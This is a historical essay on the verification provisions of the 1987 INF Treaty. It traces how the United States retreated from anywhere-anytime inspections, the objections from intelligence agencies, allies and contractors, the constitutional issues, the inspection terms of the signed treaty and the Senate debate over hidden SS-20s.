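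The plans under consideration included challenge inspections at two hours' notice and six teams of 100 inspectors stationed in each country. These figures are the reporter's paraphrase, and other accounts differ. In March officials had spoken of about 200 inspectors on each side, and TIME later gave the notice period as 24 hours. Either the plan had grown since March or officials were describing different drafts.

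Carlucci called it premature to say that the inspections went too far, and said Reagan wanted "the most effective verification that can be achieved". He had good reasons to want inspectors. There was evidence that the Soviets built the SS-25, which the treaty would permit, in the same plant as the SS-20, which it would ban, and nobody in Washington knew how many hidden missiles the Soviets might have in reserve. But he confirmed that parts of the intelligence community were objecting to the two-hour inspections and wanted "some exemptions".

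### The intelligence agencies and the Energy Department

Citing unnamed officials, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* named four agencies that objected: the CIA; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; the FBI, which hunts foreign spies inside the United States; and the Department of Energy, which designs and builds American nuclear warheads. The agencies had demanded that the treaty prohibit challenge inspections anywhere an inspector might see sensitive intelligence-gathering equipment or nuclear weapon technology. The officials spoke on August 24, the day Washington retreated from anywhere-anytime inspections, and did not say when the agencies had begun to object.

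The four agencies had different things to protect. For the CIA and the NSA, the location of a site could itself be secret. William Webster, who moved from running the FBI to running the CIA in May 1987, explained this publicly two years later, when Moscow was proposing very broad inspections in the strategic arms talks. *CIA Warns of Arms Verification Scheme* (Ottaway, 1989) reports that Webster was concerned about the locations of sensitive operations that had never been open to inspection. He said that unrestricted Soviet access to such areas would be "a very heavy price to pay" for confidence that the Soviets were not cheating. His remarks, which Ottaway called a rare public appraisal, concerned a different treaty, but the reasoning fits what the agencies asked for in 1987.

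The Energy Department's laboratories and factories served the whole American arsenal, and the missiles in the treaty were a small part of it. A Soviet team looking for a Pershing II in a warhead plant would have been surrounded by work on other weapons.

The FBI's objection probably had more to do with the inspectors themselves. Since 1981 the administration had cut the number of Soviet officials in the United States, restricted the travel of Soviet and Eastern bloc diplomats, and given the bureau more money for counterintelligence agents. The missile proposal would have brought in hundreds of new Soviet officials and sent them to defense plants, a conflict the Los Angeles Times pointed out in March. The scandal over the Marine guards at the Moscow embassy followed a month later and did nothing to ease concern, though the guards' confessions later turned out to be false and coerced.

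The exemption the agencies wanted would have been hard to write. Listing the exempt areas in the treaty would have told Moscow where Washington's most secret sites were. If Washington had kept the list secret and claimed an exemption whenever a Soviet team asked to inspect a site on it, it would have had the right of refusal that the American draft ruled out. Moscow would have had the same exemption and could have hidden a few SS-20s at a site it called an intelligence facility.

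### What an inspector could learn in a cruise missile plant

The treaty would ban ground-launched cruise missiles but not sea-launched ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Accord Believed Near on Missile Plant Inspection* explained that some American facilities made both. One manufacturer was General Dynamics, at its Convair plant in San Diego. Under the March proposal, a Soviet team could have gone to such a plant to check that it had stopped making the banned missile.

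The inspectors would first have had to tell the two missiles apart. Because the missiles were closely related, the inspectors could not have identified a banned one without knowing what a permitted one looked like. This would have given them a legitimate reason to ask for the measurements of a weapon that the treaty did not cover, and perhaps to look inside its canister.

Inspectors stationed permanently at the gates would also have learned, without going inside, how many sea-launched missiles left the plant. After a year they would have known roughly how fast the Navy was receiving them, and noticed if production sped up in a crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the final treaty let Soviet monitors stop, measure and weigh large vehicles leaving the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II and later caused a dispute of its own.

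A challenge inspection would have let a Soviet team inside a company's plant, where it might have seen the tools on the factory floor, the materials in the airframe, the test equipment and the suppliers' names on the crates. An engineer can infer a good deal from these about how a missile works and where its weaknesses are. If the company had another classified project in the next hall, the team could have asked to see that too, arguing that the hall was large enough to hold a cruise missile. Inspectors who returned several times would also have got to know the employees, which would have been a counterintelligence concern for the FBI.

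Some of this information would have been of little use to Moscow. Congress debated how many missiles to buy each year, and the trade press reported on them, so counting missiles at the gates would mostly have confirmed published figures. The damage would have come from exposing what Congress and the trade press did not discuss, which a challenge inspection was much more likely to do than a count at the gates.

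The Soviets had the same problem with the SS-20 and the SS-25. To prove that a missile leaving the plant was not an SS-20, they would have had to let Americans examine an SS-25, a strategic weapon that Washington badly wanted to know more about.

### Britain and West Germany

The two allied governments were worried about their own secrets. The Los Angeles Times reported that they objected to Soviet challenge inspections of suspected American missile sites near their sensitive military bases. An inspector on his way to an American site could learn about a nearby base without entering it, by watching its aircraft and noting its antennas.

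The Soviets had made this worse in June by demanding access to sites that the United States did not own, which could have included a British or West German base.

The bargain was also less attractive to these governments than to Washington. The treaty was between the United States and the Soviet Union, so only they would have inspection rights. If a Soviet team had seen something secret in Britain, the British could not have sent their own team to Russia. They would have had to rely on whatever the Americans found there and chose to share.

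The two allied governments had some power over the result, because the United States could not let Soviet inspectors into another country without its consent. West German objections had already delayed the American verification terms in March. But neither government seems to have wanted to use inspection to stop the treaty. Helmut Kohl had backed double zero, and West German voters strongly favored an agreement. The press learned of the allied position mainly from American officials, who had an interest in sharing the blame for a retreat. Carlucci's remark to the defense writers at least shows that some allies had raised questions before Washington decided.

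### How much the contractors objected

There is little evidence that defense companies were among the loudest opponents, although they would have had to let Soviet inspectors into their plants. Even a single public objection by a missile maker or an industry association from before August 24 is hard to find.

Senator Pete Wilson of California was among those who did raise the problem. He said in March that on-site inspection would be "one hellish problem", according to the Los Angeles Times. He had been mayor of San Diego, which had many defense plants, and he may well have been hearing from them. He was speaking for himself, however, and he thought that the problem could be overcome and that any treaty with the Soviets needed inspections.

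After the decision, an unnamed Pentagon official told TIME that the thought of Soviet inspectors tramping through a missile plant owned by Martin Marietta, which made the Pershing II, "drove our people up the wall". This is the remark that best supports the idea of a revolt by the contractors. But "our people" most naturally means the Pentagon's people, so the remark is good evidence that defense officials were alarmed about a contractor's plant but weak evidence of what the contractor thought.

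The same article quotes Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington: "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be". That is slightly overstated, because the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation, a Virginia consultancy, had designed a system of inspection teams in *Assessment of the utility of on-site inspection for INF treaty verification* and considered how it would affect American Pershing deployments. The study dealt with limits on Soviet short-range missiles rather than a ban, so it probably predates double zero. But it examined the effect on deployed missiles, which differs from the effect on a factory containing other companies' components and other programs' secrets.

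Companies may have complained privately to the Pentagon offices that bought their missiles, and they had reasons to. After the treaty took effect, General Dynamics got only four hours' notice that a Soviet team was coming to its Convair plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*. The company had to provide meals, sleeping quarters, guides and security for an event that involved about 100 people. It also had a reason not to complain publicly, since its main customer was the government that had proposed the inspections.

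### The Fourth Amendment

Private ownership raised a legal problem for the United States that the Soviet Union did not have. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and it applies to business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even federal workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. The Court had made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling liquor and guns. A missile manufacturer might have fallen under such an exception, but the owner of an ordinary warehouse that the Soviets suspected almost certainly would not have.

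A treaty could not simply override this. Treaties rank with federal statutes as the law of the land, but a plurality of the Supreme Court had concluded in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign country could free the government from the Constitution's restraints. Lawyers had long known of the issue, and Henkin addressed it in *Arms Inspection and the Constitution* (1960), during the test ban talks.

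The new law that Senator Dale Bumpers had called for in March 1987 would have dealt with only part of the problem, because Congress could create a procedure for getting a warrant but could not abolish the need for one. In *Arms Control Inspection*, David Koplow (1988) found that many of the possible inspections would be constitutional as they stood, some would need a warrant of some kind, and others the United States could not carry out at all. He wanted American negotiators to let the Fourth Amendment shape their proposals from the start.

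Anywhere-anytime inspections were hard to reconcile with warrants. Under the American proposal, a single district judge could have put the United States in breach of the treaty by refusing one. The two-hour limit would have left little time for a hearing. The judge would also have needed some evidence to justify the search, but the Soviet government would have held that evidence and might not have wanted to reveal how it came to suspect a particular building.

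Congress later found a workable solution for the treaty banning chemical weapons, at least for routine visits. Under *22 USC 6725*, if an owner withholds consent, the government must get an administrative warrant and give the judge any information it has from the treaty's international inspectorate about why the inspectors chose that site. Such a warrant is easier to justify when a neutral body chooses sites by known criteria than when a rival government acts on a suspicion.

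The American missile proposal avoided much of the difficulty because it covered only facilities that a government owned or operated, and a government can consent to a search of its own property. The Soviet draft of April brought the problem back by including private plants. The Pentagon might have avoided it by making its contractors agree to inspections as a condition of their contracts, though this would not have worked for companies without defense contracts. The contract option may be why Pentagon officials doubted in March that they needed a new law.

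Constitutional objections seem to have mattered less in August than concern about protecting secrets. The arms control agency later listed access to private property among the administration's concerns, but the officials who explained the retreat to the Los Angeles Times talked about intelligence agencies and allies.

### Whether the searches were worth the secrets

The Pentagon had been less nervous in March, when its verification expert thought the gains from inspections were well worth the risks. "There will be some pain, sure," he told the Los Angeles Times, but signing new arms agreements without on-site inspection was not in America's military or political interest. Five months later, another Pentagon official said people were being driven up the wall.

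At least one officer had gone further than the expert. Shearer, the Air Force colonel, had suggested ways the United States could benefit from admitting Soviet inspectors even if Moscow admitted no Americans in return.

Michael Krepon questioned whether even monitoring known factories, which he thought useful, was worth the espionage risk of a permanent Soviet presence. He thought searches for hidden missiles would be futile and would also expose American secrets. He told the Los Angeles Times that while the Americans opened secret doors in the Soviet Union, "they'd be opening our secret doors, too."

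This objection is strong because a right to search anywhere is more useful to someone who already knows where to look. Suppose the Soviets had a thousand buildings that could hide an SS-20 and were using one of them, and the Americans could search ten a year. If the Americans chose at random, they would have a one percent chance of finding the missile in a given year. Soviet inspectors who wanted American secrets would have had a much easier job, because they could have read in the newspapers which companies made bombers and submarines, and where, and picked their ten buildings accordingly.

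The Americans could also have learned where to look from a satellite photograph or an informer, and a single visit might then have exposed the violation. The Pentagon expert's position makes most sense if such tips were fairly common, or if the possibility of a visit would have been enough to deter the Soviets from hiding missiles. The agencies that objected would have supplied these tips, so they were best placed to judge how often an inspection would find a violation, but they also had the most to hide from Soviet inspectors.

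Richard Perle had argued that the more open society had more to learn from inspections. In 1989, Webster suggested that the Soviets might instead have the advantage, because they had "that whole wasteland" in which to conceal weapons, while American territory was easier to inspect. Both men could have been right, since an American inspector might learn more from an average visit but have much less chance of visiting the right place.

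Paul Nitze, by then the administration's senior adviser on arms control, stated the official conclusion in a speech on December 15, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. The speech is in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze said that only anytime, anywhere inspections with no possibility of refusal offered any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets could not hide a missile. But the administration believed that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was "not in our own interests". Nitze did not go as far as Krepon, since he allowed that such searches might work and objected only to the access the Soviets would get in return.

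### The records that remain closed

Almost everything known about the agencies' demands comes from officials who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously. Most of the government documents that could confirm their accounts are still secret.

The State Department publishes the main American records in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The INF negotiations have their own volume, Volume XII, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the volume on Soviet relations from 1986 to 1989. In late May 2026, the Office's *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)* still listed Volume XII as "Being Cleared", which means that agencies were reviewing its documents for secrets. It listed the volume on Western Europe from 1985 to 1988, where British and West German objections might appear, as "Being Researched", an earlier stage.

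Publication of the 52 volumes on the Reagan years has been slow. *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) describes a volume published that August as the twelfth. Wilson had begun compiling it almost exactly 14 years earlier. Nine months after it was published, the total was still 12.

The National Security Archive has published State Department briefing papers that set out American positions as of August 11, 1987, two weeks before the retreat. At least 96 White House papers on Soviet arms talks carried the codeword GRIP, and the archive has published a few of them.

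Nitze's speech is in a CIA file for the deputy director's testimony on the resources needed to monitor the treaty. The agency withheld 178 consecutive pages of the file, and another 24 further on.

The CIA's *Managing OSI Under the INF Treaty*, a two-page memo of October 23, 1987, is also only partly public. In it, the staff that coordinated the intelligence agencies commented on a plan for managing inspections by General Colin Powell, Carlucci's deputy. The staff supported the plan, including a separate inspection bureau outside the intelligence community, but wanted the government to deal with "areas of very special concern" before going ahead. The released text identifies only one of these, the allocation of resources.

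## From the August 1987 retreat to the signed treaty

On the weekend of August 22 and 23, 1987, Reagan settled the argument by approving a new American position on inspections. Officials described it to reporters on Monday, and the delegation in Geneva was to present it to the Soviets on Tuesday. The Los Angeles Times called it a retreat from a key tenet of the administration's arms control policy. The change was awkward for Reagan because, as TIME noted, he had attacked SALT II for its weak verification before his election.

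### What Washington withdrew and what it kept

Under the new position, Washington gave up continuous inspection of the Soviet plants that produced, assembled and maintained the missiles, and dropped its plan for inspectors to live at the factory gates.

It also cut back the right to send a team at short notice to the site of a suspected violation. Teams could make short-notice visits only to a few declared facilities that the two governments had chosen beforehand, and only for the first five to ten years after the missiles were gone. American and Soviet facilities in Europe would be off limits. This exemption went further than the known objections of Britain and West Germany, and the treaty did not include it.

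The press kept calling the remaining visits "challenge" inspections, though the name no longer fitted, because a government that wants to hide a missile can avoid sites the two sides have chosen beforehand.

Much of the March package survived. Each side would hand over data on its missiles and let inspectors check the figures at the start. Inspectors would also watch the host destroy missiles and launchers. Until the missiles were destroyed, each side could keep them only in designated areas and facilities or in authorized transit. The proposal also kept the provisions that helped satellites and listening posts, such as the ban on encoding test-flight measurements.

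### The reasons officials gave

The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the United States retreated mainly because American intelligence agencies and European allies opposed Soviet inspections of sensitive Western military facilities. A secondary reason, they said, was that Moscow had agreed in July to give up the missiles worldwide. Both sides would have to destroy the plants that assembled and maintained the missiles, which would make it harder for the Soviets to deploy a secret force.

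In public the administration relied on the second reason. According to TIME, the White House argued that a global ban would leave no factories or operating launch sites to inspect. State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley said the treaty would still have "the most stringent verification of any arms-control agreement in history".

The public argument gave a good reason to drop resident inspectors. If neither side could build any missiles, nobody had to count what left the factory. American negotiators had used the same argument to persuade Moscow to accept a total ban, and the Los Angeles Times later reported that Gorbachev agreed to one after hearing it. Washington would have looked foolish if it had then insisted on the full March package.

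The argument was much weaker for suspect sites, because a ban does not reduce the number of tunnels and sheds that could hold a missile. Thirty hidden SS-20s would nearly have doubled the force of 33 that Moscow could have kept under the earlier formula, while under a ban they would have been the only such missiles on either side. The officials were right that a hidden force would be harder to maintain. That is a reason to worry less about hidden missiles, but it does not make them easier to find.

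The dates also fit the private ranking better than the public one. According to the arms control agency's history, monitoring the factories no longer seemed essential once the two sides had agreed to ban the missiles globally and end production and flight-testing. But they could agree to end both only after Moscow accepted a three-year schedule for destroying the missiles. Until the foreign ministers met in Moscow on October 22 and 23, the Soviets wanted five years, during which they would have needed test flights to keep their remaining missiles reliable. Washington had therefore given up resident inspectors two months before it obtained the terms that were supposed to make them unnecessary. It may have been anticipating the treaty it wanted, since its own proposal already called for three years, but a government worried mainly about verification would probably have waited.

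The same history gives a franker account of suspect-site inspections. After Moscow accepted the global ban, the administration weighed their benefit against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. It decided that inspections "short of 'anywhere, anytime'" served American interests better.

TIME reported that a more immediate cause of the American retreat was Shevardnadze's proposal that summer for extremely strict inspections of missile sites and factories, and of chemical weapons installations. The risk that Soviet inspectors would actually come had grown, and the case for letting them in had weakened somewhat.

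### Moscow's welcome and the critics at home

The retreat was one of two breakthroughs that week. The other came on August 26, when Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle its 72 aging Pershing IA missiles once the superpowers had scrapped their own missiles. The Pershings carried American warheads, and Moscow wanted them gone. Kohl told reporters he wanted "the incumbent American President to be able to sign an accord this year".

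Gennadiy Gerasimov, the Soviet spokesman, complained that a speech Reagan had just given was a "heavy cold downpour" on relations. But he welcomed Washington's shift on inspections and said the diplomats in Geneva could now solve the remaining problems.

Gerasimov accepted the narrower version at once, although the Soviets had been claiming in public to want broader inspection than the Americans did. If they had wanted it badly, they could have protested then and embarrassed Washington. His quick acceptance is only modest evidence that the Soviets had not meant their earlier demands, because a government in a hurry to sign a treaty might have done the same even if it had meant them.

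American conservatives were furious. James Hackett, an arms control specialist at the Heritage Foundation, said the new arrangements "do not guarantee that the Soviets won't cheat". Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, usually a firm ally of the White House, predicted a "hue and cry for stronger verification measures". Conservatives in Reagan's party were already unhappy with him for supporting a Central American peace plan that they thought would undermine the Nicaraguan contras.

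According to TIME, some supporters of arms control were disappointed too, because they thought the administration had missed a chance to set a precedent for strict verification in other treaties. The next treaty was supposed to halve the long-range arsenals, which would still leave thousands of warheads for inspectors to check. Washington had refused to allow anywhere-anytime inspections for a total ban, so it would find them harder to demand for a treaty under which inspections might reveal even more.

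The administration continued to treat Soviet inspection offers largely as publicity. In December, the Reagan Library's *Background Book for Meeting Between President Reagan and General Secretary Gorbachev* (1987), the briefing papers for the Washington summit, told the president that the Soviets "hope to convince Western publics they are more serious about verification than we". By then, the American retreat had given the Soviets some evidence for that claim.

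### The draft of September 14

In early September Reagan overruled his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles in a version without nuclear warheads, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019). A treaty that allowed conventional missiles of the same range would have required inspectors to tell two nearly identical weapons apart, perhaps by looking inside them. Because the treaty banned both kinds, a missile of a listed type was illegal whatever it carried.

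On September 14 the American delegation presented a revised treaty and, for the first time, a separate protocol with detailed inspection rules. Reagan's statement that day, published by the Reagan Library (1987), described a ban on production, modernization and flight-testing. Both sides would destroy their longer-range missiles within three years and their shorter-range ones within one. He promised verification "tailored to a double global zero outcome" and repeated that he preferred no treaty to one he could not effectively verify.

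The statement included a complaint that the Soviets had yet to supply key details and that some of the details they had supplied were not good enough. It gave no figures for the number of inspections, the notice period or the size of the teams, and Reagan did not mention that his government had cut its demands three weeks earlier.

The complaint had some basis, since Soviet negotiators were still resisting short notice and thorough searches even at declared sites. The Americans wanted inspectors to arrive within a few hours of naming a site, so that the host could not move anything. After August they no longer asked to search outside declared sites, but within them they still wanted to look into every structure or container that could hold a missile, a missile stage or a launcher.

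Washington wrote the protocol in consultation with the five allied countries that hosted its missiles. The draft protected sensitive information and required inspectors not to interfere unnecessarily with a site's other work. It also barred the host from cancelling an inspection once it had begun. The Americans insisted on precise rules so that the two sides would have less to argue about later.

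Moscow came to agree with Washington on inspections over the autumn. In October the Americans offered to let each host country fly the visiting teams around its own territory if the Soviets accepted the rest of the American procedures. This helped with the transport problem that the Soviets had raised when objecting to short-notice inspections. It also suited any host that did not want foreign aircraft over its military sites.

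The exchange of data went more slowly. The Soviets handed theirs over in four installments between October 26 and December 2, six days before the signing. The final data listed 1,752 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones as of November 1. The data mattered more after August because inspectors could now visit only the sites listed in the exchange.

### The SS-25 and the return of resident inspectors

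The administration had dropped resident inspectors because it assumed there would be no missile production left to watch. Production of the SS-20 would end, but Moscow could go on building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. Large missiles are built in stages, each with its own rocket motor. Shortly before the October meeting in Moscow, the Soviets said that the first stages of the two missiles were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable", according to the arms control agency. An inspector could not easily tell these stages apart by sight.

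The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant had produced both the SS-20 and the SS-25. A canister leaving the plant might hold a legal SS-25 or an illegal SS-20, and a satellite could not show which.

American sources disagree about who revived the idea of stationing inspectors at the gates of missile plants. The arms control agency wrote that the Soviets returned to what had been an American idea and offered continuous monitoring at Votkinsk. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that American negotiators had pressed for inspection of SS-25 plants, and that the Soviets had countered by demanding access to American plants that made both ground-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles. Both accounts may be partly right, since the Americans could have raised the problem and the Soviets could have suggested the familiar solution. Either way, Washington recovered part of the inspection plan it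 had withdrawn in August, and in exchange had to accept resident Soviet inspectors at an American plant.

For a while it looked as if the Soviets would monitor the cruise missile plants. Officials told the newspaper that the American site would probably be in Southern California. They expected the monitoring to start after the three-year destruction period and last ten years. Within weeks the site had changed to Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had produced stages for the Pershing II. The arms control agency names Magna but doesn't explain how the negotiators chose it.

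Article XI of the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) allowed each side to monitor any plant where the other assembled a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned solid-fuel ballistic missile. Votkinsk qualified because of the SS-25. A country without such a plant had to open an agreed former factory for banned ballistic missiles. This second rule applied to the United States, and because it covered only ballistic missiles, a factory that made cruise missiles could not qualify. The clause therefore kept resident Soviet inspectors away from sea-launched cruise missiles, though the text does not show whether that was the purpose.

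The exchange was equal in form but served different needs. The Americans needed to monitor Votkinsk because a forbidden missile could have left the factory disguised as a permitted one. The Soviets had less to find at Magna, which had stopped making Pershing stages, although their resident inspectors might learn something about the stages it still made for other missiles. Under the treaty, both sides would lose the right to monitor a factory if, after the first two years, neither assembled a lookalike missile for 12 consecutive months. The Soviet inspectors could therefore stay in Utah only as long as Votkinsk kept assembling missiles like the SS-25.

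Article VI limited how closely a permitted missile could resemble a banned one by allowing them to share only one similar stage. The inspectors at Votkinsk could therefore check a missile by measuring its stages.

Monitoring the factory would not reveal any SS-20s hidden among SS-25s at the bases. Washington could not inspect SS-25 bases, but up to six times a year it could ask Moscow to open the sliding roofs at one base and bring out the missiles on their launchers. The Soviets had six hours to comply, and had to leave everything in view until 12 hours after the request so that satellites could photograph it. This right would end when a strategic arms treaty took effect, or after three years at the latest. The Americans could see a sensitive base without entering it, and the Soviets did not need to ask for a matching visit.

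### The inspection terms of the treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on December 8. Three days later the five allied host countries signed an agreement in Brussels consenting to inspections on their territory. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which hosted Soviet missiles, gave their consent in notes over the next month.

Baseline inspections were to take place between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. When a side closed a site, the other could send a team within 60 days to confirm the closure. Inspectors would also attend the destruction of the missiles. An exchange of letters on December 7 also allowed the Americans up to six visits to silos that had once held SS-4s.

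Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. No more than half of a year's visits could be to any one host country, so the Soviets could not make all of a year's visits to West Germany.

These visits covered current and former missile bases, storage depots, repair shops, training centers and similar sites, but not missile factories. Baseline and close-out inspections also excluded missile factories, although plants that had made launchers were open to inspection. The treaty therefore gave inspectors no access to the factories that had built the missiles, apart from the gates at Votkinsk and Magna. The American agencies and companies that had feared Soviet engineers on the factory floor got most of what they wanted.

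The inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a short-notice visit was to work. Up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport, such as Moscow or Irkutsk in the Soviet Union and Washington or San Francisco in the United States. The host checked that their equipment could not do anything unrelated to the treaty. The team leader then named the site, and the host had nine hours to get the inspectors there. Within an hour of hearing the name, the host generally had to stop removing anything the treaty covered from the site, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988).

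At the site, the host gave the team a diagram and a count of the missiles and equipment there. The inspectors had 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed, to check the count. They could guard the exits, patrol the perimeter and stop vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

Under the search rules, inspectors could enter a building or open a container only if it was at least as large as one of the items they were looking for. They could not enter a room whose door was too small for any missile, even if the room itself was big enough. They could not open the canister of a missile that the treaty permitted, but they could measure it and use radiation detectors on it. If inspectors returned to a former base and found a large covered object, the host had to show that it was not a banned missile, but could do so by weighing it or lifting part of the cover. Inspectors could not use their own cameras,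 so their escorts took the photographs on instant film, and each side kept a print.

Most of these rules protected secrets without giving the host a right to refuse. Inspectors looking for something as long as a bus had no need to open a filing cabinet, and the protocol did not let them. Such limits would have met some of the objections to the March proposal, but not the fear of letting inspectors near a secret site at all. The White House told the Senate that the short-notice inspections would protect forces outside the treaty and "other sensitive intelligence and defense facilities", which was close to what the CIA and the other agencies had demanded.

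Each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at the other's plant, and the host could reject individuals on the other side's list. The plant could have one main gate for missile shipments and at most two other exits, which the inspectors watched with sensors. The inspectors could image a canister's contents without opening it, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside. They could travel up to 50 km from the plant for leisure if their escorts agreed.

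The table sets these terms beside the earlier American positions. Washington did not announce figures for every item.

| | March proposal | August position | September draft | Signed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Declared sites, and suspect sites that a government owned or operated | A few declared sites chosen beforehand, none in Europe for short-notice visits | Declared sites, including some in allied countries | Listed bases and support sites, current and former, but not missile factories; gates of two plants |
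| Notice | Short; press reports gave 2 or 24 hours | Short, no figure announced | A few hours between naming the site and arrival | Arrival within nine hours of naming the site |
| Right of refusal | None, even at suspect sites | No general right to visit suspect sites | Host could not cancel an inspection in progress | None at listed sites; no right to visit others |
| Resident inspectors | About 200 from each side, at 6 to 14 facilities | None | Apparently none | Up to 30 from each side, at one plant |
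| Duration | Not announced | Five to ten years after elimination | Not announced | 13 years for short-notice visits and monitoring at the gates |

The largest change between March and December was in which sites inspectors could visit. In March an official had told the Los Angeles Times that inspectors could visit a suspect facility "on demand". The treaty prohibited missiles outside the listed areas and facilities unless they were in transit, but a government that suspected such a violation could not send inspectors to look. It could use its satellites or complain in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body the treaty set up to discuss such disputes.

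Official language blurred this difference. In November, officials spoke of an agreement on five inspections a year of "suspect sites", but the final treaty provided for 20 visits a year, all to listed sites. Reagan's briefing book for the summit promised visits to "certain declared sites suspected of illegal activity". A reader who missed the word "declared" could have thought that the March proposal had survived.

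### Nitze's defense of the treaty

On December 15, Paul Nitze told the National Press Club why the administration considered these terms sufficient.

Nitze said that for verification to be effective, the United States had to be able to tell, in time to respond, whether the other side had exceeded the treaty's limits in any "militarily significant way". This was very close to Nixon's "adequate" standard, which the Reagan administration had claimed to be replacing, although the treaty's inspections were far more intrusive than anything Nixon had obtained.

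Nitze argued that a few hidden missiles would not matter much by that standard. He said the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing, so they could not sustain a force worth having. The negotiators had taken this idea seriously. The Americans had at first opposed letting the Soviets destroy missiles by launching them, because data from the flights might help keep a secret force reliable. They eventually allowed each side up to 100 such launches, all in the first six months and with strict limits on the data the missiles could transmit.

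The argument was weakest for the SS-20, the missile that worried the West most. Moscow could legally keep testing the SS-25 and training crews on it, and some of that experience might have carried over to a hidden SS-20. A government could also threaten someone with a few hidden missiles in a crisis without having great confidence in them. But the Soviets would still have had thousands of permitted warheads on other missiles, so it is hard to see why they would have risked the treaty for a few more.

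Nitze acknowledged that the treaty could not rule out hidden missiles, the shortcoming Hackett had complained about in August. He said that only anytime, anywhere inspections offered hope of ruling them out, but that granting Moscow the same right was not in American interests.

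## The Senate debate and thirteen years of inspections

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the administration had long expected verification to be the hardest part to sell. On July 8, 1987, while Washington was still demanding anywhere-anytime inspections, Frank Carlucci warned White House chief of staff Howard Baker that verification could be "fertile ground" for senators. It was easier to explain than the technical side of missiles, he wrote, and it appealed to Americans who distrusted Moscow. His memo is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*.

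Carlucci attached a speech by Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman who was running for president. One of Kemp's conditions for accepting a treaty was inspection of "suspect sites on demand". Carlucci worried that conservatives would turn Kemp's conditions into a litmus test. Six weeks later the administration gave up on-demand inspection.

He also attached a memo from Caspar Weinberger, then the defense secretary, who thought the American proposals as they stood were unlikely to achieve high standards of verification. Weinberger wrote that if Washington trusted Moscow enough for on-site inspection to work, it probably would not need a treaty. Carlucci added that Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, had testified to only 30 to 40 percent confidence in verification. Both men expressed these doubts before the August retreat, so at least two senior officials were unsure that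 even the original demands would be enough.

By November Richard Perle, who had left the Pentagon, was telling Baker's aide Rhett Dawson that he might not be able to support the treaty. He complained of an "almost frantic negotiating climate" and of concessions on verification. Dawson suspected that Perle had called mainly to save his ally Frank Gaffney's nomination to a Pentagon post, but he still took the concerns seriously.

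### The Froot Loops plan

That same month the administration briefly tried to revive anywhere-anytime inspections. The reporter Michael Gordon described the attempt in a January 1988 article, which is among the clippings in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). Max Kampelman, the chief American arms negotiator, flew to Geneva with Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff, who proposed a new idea to the Soviets. If they asked to inspect a harmless American site, such as a factory that made Froot Loops breakfast cereal, Washington would consult the company and let them in, but it could refuse requests to inspect highly sensitive sites. Each country would keep a secret list of the places it would refuse to open.

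This was roughly the exemption the intelligence agencies had wanted in the summer. The American negotiators in Geneva did not like it. Some wondered what would happen if the Soviets put too many sites on their list, and others thought some American installations were too secret to write down even on a secret list. The Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov dismissed the plan, and Washington dropped it.

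The episode makes the August decision look less settled than it did at the time. Three months later, someone in the White House still wanted the broad right, even with the loophole any exemption would create. The engineering journalist John Adam reported, in another clipping in the file, that participants thought the government had analyzed some questions hastily, including whether to allow suspect-site inspections at all.

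### How many SS-20s

Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina led the opposition when hearings began in January 1988. His main charge on verification was that Moscow was already hiding between 165 and 300 SS-20s beyond the 650 it had declared.

American agencies disagreed about the true number. The most detailed account comes from the New York City Tribune, which relied on unnamed sources, so its figures deserve some caution. The Tribune reported that the CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 in 1987, fewer than the Soviets later declared, and had since raised their estimate to 700. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated 1,000 to 1,200. A draft of the government's joint estimate for 1988 gave a figure of 950.

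Much of this disagreement was about spare missiles. The Tribune worked from 441 deployed missiles. One spare for each would bring the total to 882, while four would bring it to about 2,200, close to the highest estimate. Nobody had seen the spares, so an analyst's total depended largely on what he assumed about Soviet plans to reload.

According to the newspaper, Carlucci, by then defense secretary, asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Leonard Perroots, to lower his number. One source said Perroots was told he could be blamed for endangering the treaty. He refused because, he argued, no new intelligence justified a change.

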